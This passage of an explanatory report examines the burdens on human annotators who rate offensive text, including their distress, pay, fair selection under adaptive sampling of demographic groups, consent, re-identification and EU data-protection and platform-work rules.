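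Even if these changes helped, they would be unsuitable for research on offensiveness because they alter what people rate. In the three groups with altered text, the average rating of the hateful comments was 0.28 to 0.38 points lower, a larger difference than the 0.19 points between men and women in the POPQUORN sample.

Blurring and greyscale are the equivalent for images, and Facebook offers both to its moderators. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested them with a simulated moderation task of 32 mostly disturbing images. They randomly assigned 309 people to see the images blurred, in greyscale or unmodified. Mood and anxiety worsened about equally in all three groups, and the groups had similar numbers of unwanted memories in the following minutes. In a second experiment, 365 people chose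 the format themselves. About 70% preferred unmodified images, and those who chose blur or greyscale fared no better.

The first of these experiments was large enough to detect a fairly small effect, so it is good evidence that the two techniques do little in a short session. This may be because people imagine what they cannot see, as participants shown blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into picturing the missing details. Earlier results were mixed. In one test that Lewitzka and colleagues review, working moderators had more positive feelings after two weeks of greyscale images and fewer after two weeks of blurred ones. Their negative feelings did not change in either case.

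Showing annotators pleasant videos or images during breaks has also had mixed results. Park and colleagues cite a study in which cheerful videos reduced negative emotions among people annotating footage of car accidents. They also cite a test with text about sexism, racism and threats, in which cute and relaxing images made no difference. Neither result shows the effect of an ordinary break.

Employers have tried training and counselling. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators whose employer, TaskUs, offered them resilience training during paid working hours. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average score for secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout scores rose slightly,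 from 17.5 to 18.0, although the abstract lists burnout among the outcomes that declined.

The stable scores are encouraging, but the study had no control group, and its researchers work for the company that ran the training. Only 131 of the 311 moderators supplied the last measurement. Their average stress score at the start was 20.2, which implies about 21.8 for the other 180. Some of those 180 had joined too late for the last measurement, but if more stressed moderators were also more likely to leave, the later average makes the job look safer than it is.

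In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's well-being service had lower secondary trauma scores than those who did not, but their distress was not significantly lower. Moderators chose whether to use the service, so the service may not have caused the difference. Those who worried more about confidentiality tended to have more distress and trauma symptoms, whether or not they used the service.

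The usual advice is to limit annotators' exposure. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends no more than three hours a day, regular breaks, and meetings where people can raise problems. It calls such precautions "enough" to protect annotators' mental health, but that claim goes beyond the evidence, because the three-hour limit does not come from an experiment. Given how much moods fell in 18 minutes in the Korean experiment, three hours of hateful text may be far too long for some people.

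*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) advises researchers to spread difficult tasks across a team, but adaptive sampling from a small pool concentrates them on a few people. A cap on the number of texts per person would prevent this, but once everyone in the group had reached the cap, the researcher would have to recruit more people or accept a less precise estimate.

Researchers can easily give annotators the right to skip a text. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* suggests that this right might partly explain its low rates of reported harm, but does not test this, and one annotator pointed out that just being asked to consider a task could be upsetting. Skipping can also bias the estimate, just as dropping out can. Researchers can at least record every skip and report how the rate differs between groups, so that readers can see how large the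 bias might be.

### What annotators earn

Academic studies usually state an hourly rate, and recent rates fall in a fairly narrow range. POPQUORN paid $12 an hour. Arzberger and colleagues paid £9, which counted as a "good wage" on Prolific, and *Activating the Annotator* paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars, which was above the platform's minimum. The four agency workers who annotated potentially toxic text for *Directed Social Regard* earned US$15 an hour.

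People may earn more or less than the stated hourly rate because studies on crowdsourcing platforms often pay a fixed sum based on an expected time. Participants in Arzberger and colleagues' study took between 10 and 67 minutes, averaging 32. If everyone received £4.80, the pay for 32 minutes at £9.00 an hour, the slowest person earned about £4.30 an hour. A fixed price per text would similarly reduce the hourly pay of people who need longer to recover from an upsetting comment.

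Outsourced data work, in which technology companies hire people through contractors, can last for months or years and has different problems. The best recent figures for the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, which surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer, which they may need if the work harms their mental health.

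Many of these workers also wait for tasks without pay. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week reduce real earnings to about $13.60 an hour, and eight reduce them to about $11.80. The survey may overstate how common these conditions are, because a union that wants to organise the workforce may reach dissatisfied workers more easily.

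Advertised pay is much higher. On December 5, 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*). But advertised rates are a poor guide to what somebody would earn by rating comments for offensiveness. The listings include jobs for programmers, lawyers and doctors, and an advertisement doesn't guarantee any hours. Rates also vary by platform. For the same kind of work, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one (AITraining.jobs, *The AI Training Rate Card*).

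| Work | Hourly pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and offensiveness ratings, crowdsourced (2023) | $12 | Stated by researchers |
| Fairness judgements on Prolific (2026) | £9.00 | Stated by researchers |
| Ratings of plausibly hateful posts, crowdsourced (2026) | CAD 15–20 | Stated by researchers |
| Potentially toxic text, agency workers (2026) | $15 | Stated by researchers |
| US data workers employed by contractors (2025) | $15 | Median reported by workers, before unpaid waiting |
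| AI training jobs of all kinds (December 2026) | $50 | Median in advertisements |

At $15 an hour and 11 seconds per comment, the 3,000 extra labels in the example of a large project would cost about $140 in wages. Doubling the hourly rate for the whole group, including for the 5,000 labels it would have supplied anyway, would add less than $400. For short texts, most research budgets can cover higher pay for the people who supply more labels, and a shortage of suitable people limits projects more than the cost of their time.

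Adaptive sampling could also create unpaid waiting. Someone from a small group who stays available for the next batch may wait until the slowest participant finishes the current one, then receive no request. No study has measured this, but researchers could avoid it by paying people for time on call, or by recruiting separately for each batch without promising further work.

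## Ethical argument: is it fair to ask some groups for more labels?

Mehrotra and colleagues warn that members of the groups sampled more heavily, who are often already marginalised, will do more of the work. They want researchers to tell participants this and to reflect it in their pay.

In the original tests of the method, the groups that did more work were only sometimes marginalised ones. For offensiveness ratings, for example, Black and Asian annotators supplied fewer labels than under uniform sampling. To tell participants truthfully who does more work, researchers have to count the labels. Members of a marginalised group that is asked for fewer labels have a different complaint, that researchers learn less about their views.

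PDI also oversamples some groups only because their members disagree with one another. These participants would assume that the model misrepresents them, and it would be wrong to tell them that it does.

### The group's total and each member's load

A group can supply more labels without any of its members doing more work, if the researcher recruits more of them. This also gives a better estimate, because a second rating by the same person adds less information than a rating by somebody new. If each person gives m ratings, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the variance of the group's average is larger than it would be with independent ratings by a factor called the design effect:

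1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose five people give ten labels each and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so their 50 labels carry as much information as about 18 independent ones (50/2.8). The table shows what happens if the researcher wants 80 labels instead.

| People | Labels per person | Group total | Equivalent number of independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 18 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 |
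| 8 | 10 | 80 | 29 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 44 |

Asking the same five people for 30 more labels adds about as much information as getting one label each from two new people. Collecting all 80 labels from 16 people instead more than doubles the information, and each person gives five labels, half as many as each of the original five gave before the extra 30. However many texts the five people rate, their labels can never carry more information than 5/ρ, or 25, independent labels.

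A correlation of 0.2 is realistic, since the re-analysis of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings by Maurer and colleagues implies one of about 0.25.

Recruiting people costs money too, so one label per person is rarely the best choice. If it costs F to recruit somebody and k to buy each label, the most precise estimate for a given sum comes from asking each person for

m = √[ (F/k) · (1 − ρ)/ρ ]

labels. With ρ = 0.2, this is twice the square root of F/k. If recruiting one person costs as much as 25 labels, each should give ten. POPQUORN's 50 ratings per person would be the best number for estimating a group mean only if recruiting someone cost as much as 625 labels, which is almost two hours of rating at 11 seconds per comment. (Its creators also needed several ratings of each text, which is a different aim.) If the texts are upsetting and a researcher counts that as part of k, the best load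 per person is lower still.

When a group has many available members, the fairer design is usually also the more precise one. Fairness and precision conflict when only a few members are available, as with the three Muslim immigrants who labelled every tweet in HS-Brexit. Researchers are partly responsible for some shortages. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable. Making a task work on phones could therefore enlarge a small pool of annotators.

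Spreading the work across more annotators does not remove the burden. If even 18 minutes of reading hateful comments lowers people's mood, 16 annotators will feel slightly worse instead of five feeling somewhat worse. That still seems better, particularly if harm rises steeply with heavy exposure, as the survey of content moderators suggests it might.

### What research ethics says about selection

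Annotators are partly workers and partly research participants, and medical researchers have argued for decades about whom they may ask to take part in studies. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979, is a common starting point. The report, as reproduced in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, treats who should receive the benefits of research and who should bear its burdens as a question of justice. It calls a burden unjust when researchers impose it "unduly".

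That leaves open what "unduly" means. MacKay and Saylor, in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection*, argue that fair selection consists of four separate requirements, which can conflict:

- **Fair inclusion:** studies should include enough people from different groups for the knowledge to benefit all of them.
- **Fair burden sharing:** where taking part is on balance a burden, people should share that burden fairly.
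- **Fair opportunity:** where taking part is on balance a benefit, people should have a fair chance to do so.
- **Fair distribution of third-party risks:** the choice of participants should not put unfair risks on people outside the study.

Inclusion is the best argument for oversampling. A US law of 1993 requires clinical trials to include enough women and members of minority groups for a valid analysis of whether the results differ for them. A sample that mirrors the population often has too few members of minority groups for that. MacKay and Saylor also describe how researchers excluded pregnant women to protect them, which left pregnant women without knowledge of which treatments were safe and effective. The international guidelines of CIOMS, a council of medical science organisations, used to label whole groups as vulnerable. According to *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines*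 (2016), they were revised partly because this may have led to routine exclusion. Asking marginalised annotators for fewer labels in order to protect them could exclude them in the same way.

Burden sharing is an argument against asking for more labels from groups that are already burdened. MacKay and Saylor quote the Belmont Report on whether it is appropriate to place "further burdens on already burdened persons", and conclude that people with fewer existing burdens are best placed to take on new ones. They also cite arguments that some risks are too high to ask of anyone, however much others would benefit. For annotators, this would mean limiting the hours each person spends on abusive text, no matter how much precision extra hours would add.

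Which requirement matters more depends on the task. Rating office emails for politeness at $12 an hour is probably a small benefit to people who choose to do it. If so, oversampling older people gives them more of that benefit, and the groups that lose labels have the stronger complaint. Reading threats and slurs for hours is more likely to be a burden. MacKay and Saylor count pay among the benefits, so it can change the balance, but researchers should be careful with this argument. People who badly need money may accept work that harms them, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the work is good for them.

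Third-party risks are easy to miss because they fall on people who never rated anything. If a study finds that older people are less offended by a certain insult, readers may assume this of every older person they meet, and extra labels make the finding more precise and so more likely to be quoted. Mehrotra and colleagues caution against reading group averages as fixed traits or as facts about individuals. But a stereotype based on a model's imitation of older people could be worse, and human labels can correct it.

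A draft of the CIOMS guidelines offers a useful test. It says researchers should select participants without regard to race, ethnicity, economic status or gender unless they have a "sound ethical or scientific reason" (quoted in ACRP, 2016). ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, asked for age to be added to the discussion, and PDI's main tests focused on age.

PDI has a sound scientific reason to collect more labels from some groups if the model's error really differs between groups and the extra labels make the estimates for the targeted groups more useful. The second condition is doubtful at present, because the targeted groups' gains in the replays could easily be due to chance. Equal quotas can require more labels, but they might be easier to defend because they would probably give a small group a much more accurate estimate.

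### Who benefits from the extra labels

One objection is that annotators may gain little from the work. PDI corrects the estimates in one study but does not change the model, so the next researcher who uses that model has to ask the same groups again and, if the pool is small, the same few people. The benefits go to the researcher, and perhaps to a company that would otherwise have had to build a better model.

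*The Consensus Trap* describes data annotation in general as undervalued and largely invisible labour, some of it emotionally taxing. Some of it is unpaid. For *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), nine undergraduates, at least three of whom identified as neurodivergent, volunteered to label text about autism. The researchers described the material in advance and let the volunteers withdraw at any time. Some volunteers took part because they cared deeply about the subject. This shows that people may want to speak for their group, and that research can easily come to depend on their goodwill.

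Paying annotators answers only part of the objection. In *Benefit Sharing*, Simm notes that health research traditionally compensated the people directly involved, while agriculture introduced the idea that whole communities can have a claim because they have looked after biological resources. By analogy, a group whose members keep correcting how a model represents them could ask for a say in how researchers use the results. It could also ask researchers to share the labels so that later studies need fewer new ones.

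One argument for oversampling is that asking a small group for the fewest labels is not always fairest. A uniform sample still asks some members of the group to read the texts, but too few for researchers to learn much about the group's views. In the earlier example with two groups, uniform sampling took 20 labels from the small group and produced an interval of ±24 percentage points. Those annotators did the work, and researchers still could not tell what their group thought.

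Misrepresenting a group also harms it, at least when somebody acts on the result. If a platform used GPT-5.2's labels to decide which comments older users find offensive, its figure for people aged 50 or older could be wrong by about 25 points. Those users would be subject to rules based on that figure, even though none of them had to read anything upsetting for the study.

These arguments support oversampling when it can produce a usable estimate and the researcher can keep each person's workload low. They are much weaker when the same three or four people would have to do all the extra work, because each would carry a heavy load and add little information. They also assume that somebody will use the estimate. If a company collects thousands of extra ratings from a group and then sets one threshold for everybody, the group gets nothing for the extra work beyond its wages.

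### Including the burden in the allocation

The rules for dividing a budget treated every label as equally costly. Suppose instead that a label from a given group has a cost c, which could include distress as well as money. The researcher then minimises the sum of the group variances, s²/n, for a given total cost. The last unit of cost should reduce the sum equally in every group, so s²/(n²c) must be the same everywhere, and the number of labels is

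n ∝ s/√c

If c doubles for one group, its number of labels relative to the other groups falls by a factor of √2, or about 29%. In the two-group example, the division with the smallest summed variance gave the small group 127 of 200 labels. Doubling c for that group reduces this to 110 and widens its interval only from ±9.5 to ±10.2 points, so the group does 13% less work for a small loss of precision. As c rises further, the group has less and less say. If c were ten times as high, the group would supply 71 labels and its interval would be ±12.8 points.

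How much the cost matters depends on the researcher's aim. For the p-norms that Aznag and colleagues use, the same calculation gives

n ∝ s^(2p/(p+1)) / c^(1/(p+1))

Doubling the burden of labelling for a group reduces its relative number of labels by 29% when p is 1 and by 21% when p is 2. When only the worst-off group counts, p is infinite and the burden has no effect on how labels are divided. A researcher who promises equal precision to every group can collect fewer labels from everyone, but cannot spare one group. That group's annotators then have to be protected in another way, for example by giving each person less work.

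It is also unclear what number to use for c. If c stands for money, it is high for a group that is hard to recruit, so the rule would reduce that group's share of the labels because its members are scarce. Similarly, a researcher who doubled the pay of an oversampled group and entered the new rate into the formula would ask that group for fewer labels. Extra pay meant as compensation should therefore come from a separate budget or stay out of c.

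If c stands for distress, someone has to decide how much more distressing a task is for one group than for another, and there is little evidence on this. A researcher who assumes that a group is fragile will collect fewer labels from it, which repeats the mistake of classing whole groups as vulnerable. The distress of labelling a text probably depends more on how many texts the annotator has already read than on their group. In that case, giving each person fewer texts reduces c directly, and the researcher should do this before reducing the group's share of the labels.

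### Caps, recruitment, pay and stopping rules

When the pool of annotators is small, capping the number of texts each person rates reduces precision only slightly. If five people each rate 50 texts and ρ is 0.2, their 250 labels are worth about 23 independent ones. If each person rates only ten texts, their 50 labels are worth about 18, so the cap reduces the work by 80% and the information by 23%.

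The researcher has to build the cap into the design from the start. If people drop out of the draw when they reach their limit, their remaining texts can no longer be selected, and the weights in the estimate are wrong. One solution is to give each person a random list of ten texts before the first round and use the adaptive rule to choose only among those.

Recruiting more widely is better where possible, but it takes time and money, and for some groups there may be nobody else to recruit.

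Higher pay compensates annotators for the burden but doesn't reduce it. It costs little when the texts are short. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that several industry teams have experimented with new pay structures and mental health resources for annotators. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) recommends paying more than the minimum wage in the annotator's country, and more for complex tasks. It also recommends anonymous feedback forms, so that annotators can complain without fear of retribution.

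It is harder to decide how to calculate the extra pay. The organisers of the feminist annotation workshops in *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) debated whether to measure contributions by articles or by time. They doubted that either would be fair, because the work would take more time or emotional effort from some participants than from others. The problem with paying by group is that two people would earn different rates for the same task because of their age or race. Paying a premium to everyone who rates more than a certain number of texts avoids this. Members of the oversampled groups would receive it if they do more work, as would anyone else who does.

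A stopping rule limits how many labels the group is asked for. In the two-group example, an interval of ±10 points for the small group takes about 115 labels, and one of ±15 points takes about 51. A researcher who needs to know only whether a group's rate is nearer 20% or 60% can stop at the wider interval and ask for less than half the work. It is safer to check the interval at a few fixed points than after every label, because a researcher who checks every time will tend to stop when the interval happens to be too narrow. The researcher should also return to uniform sampling if the burn-in shows no difference in model error, since the extra requests would then have no purpose.

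For most studies, it is probably best to recruit more widely first, then cap the load per person, and then pay for any extra work that remains. Cost-weighted allocation is a last resort for when no more annotators can be recruited from the group and the texts are harmful, because it is the only one of these measures that works by collecting fewer labels from one group than from the others.

### Consent and re-identification

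Consent is more complicated under adaptive sampling because nobody knows at the start how many labels each person will supply. Setting a cap solves much of this problem because participants can be told the maximum number before they agree. Researchers should also tell them what kind of text they will read, that the study uses details such as their age to decide whom to ask again, and that they can stop without losing the pay they have earned.

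It is less obvious whether to tell people that the model represents their group badly. An older annotator who hears this may start to emphasise how older people differ. Nobody has tested this with PDI, but *Activating the Annotator* warns that somebody could use any framing before the labelling to produce the distribution of labels they want. One compromise is to tell all participants, in the same words, that the study will ask some groups more often than others, and to explain afterwards which groups and why.

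Mehrotra and colleagues also mention the risk of someone identifying participants from their demographic details. This is easier in small groups. Two genders, ten age brackets, three racial groups and three levels of education give 180 possible profiles, so the 262 people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN would average fewer than 1.5 per profile. A unique profile doesn't reveal a name, but somebody who knows that a colleague took part might use it to find her row in the data and read all her ratings. Asking the same few people for more labels makes it more likely that someone will recognise them, and exposes more of their ratings if that happens.

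*Activating the Annotator* removes the platform's worker identification numbers before data is released. This is necessary but leaves the workers' profiles intact. Researchers can also store broad age bands instead of exact brackets and publish each trait separately. However, publishing traits separately would prevent other researchers from using the data to test for errors in combined groups or to replay a method like PDI.

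It also conflicts with calls for more documentation. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how people labelled a dataset, includes questions about who the annotators are and why that matters, and *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* recommends that datasets record annotators' identities and contributions. The study with nine student volunteers made a sensible compromise by reporting that four were gender minorities and at least three were neurodivergent, but withholding each person's details.

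### EU rules on sensitive data

In the European Union, the rules depend on which traits the error predictor uses. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. The text quoted by CED (2026), a European dentists' association, lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation and some genetic and biometric data. PDI's predictor for POPQUORN would avoid Article 9 because it used only age, gender and education, which are not on the list. However, the sarcasm test used ethnicity, and a study like HS-Brexit depends on religion. The usual solution is to rely on the exception for participants' explicit consent.

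Since July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has provided another possible legal basis. The EU's AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that provide or use other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and for the newly covered organisations the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article doesn't oblige these organisations to look for bias.

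A company that checks whether its moderation model treats religious minorities fairly might meet these conditions. A political scientist who wants to estimate how sarcastic different groups find a set of replies probably would not. The safeguards are also awkward for a labelling study:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The poor results of persona prompting would help to show this.
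- Nobody else may receive or access the sensitive data, which would be difficult if a crowdsourcing platform supplies it and would rule out publishing it.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Other researchers then could not check the analysis.

The AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption probably does not cover a commercial model such as GPT-5.2, even when academics use it, because it was not developed solely for research. Data protection law applies either way, and explicit consent remains the simpler basis for most studies.

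The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed that data need not always count as personal even if somebody could use them to identify an individual, which might have loosened the rules for annotator profiles without names. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states rejected this in October 2026 and want to keep the existing definition, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, from late November, adds that the definition of scientific research, which will help to determine which projects can use the GDPR's more flexible research rules, is also undecided. Until the negotiations end, researchers should continue to treat annotator profiles without names as personal data.

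Annotators who find work through a platform may also have rights under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which covers platform work performed in the EU wherever the platform is based. Platforms that distribute tasks automatically must explain to workers, by their first working day, how their personal data influence the decisions. This is close to the openness that Mehrotra and colleagues ask for. The directive also forbids platforms to use personal data to infer someone's ethnicity, religion, migration status or health. PDI uses traits that people have stated themselves, so it would not break this rule, but a platform that guessed missing ethnicities to run PDI would break it.

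The directive leaves some doubt about who is responsible when a researcher runs the sampling rule and the platform only passes on the requests. It also takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by December 2, 2026. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all but four missed it. Annotators in most of the EU may therefore have to wait before they can rely on these rights.
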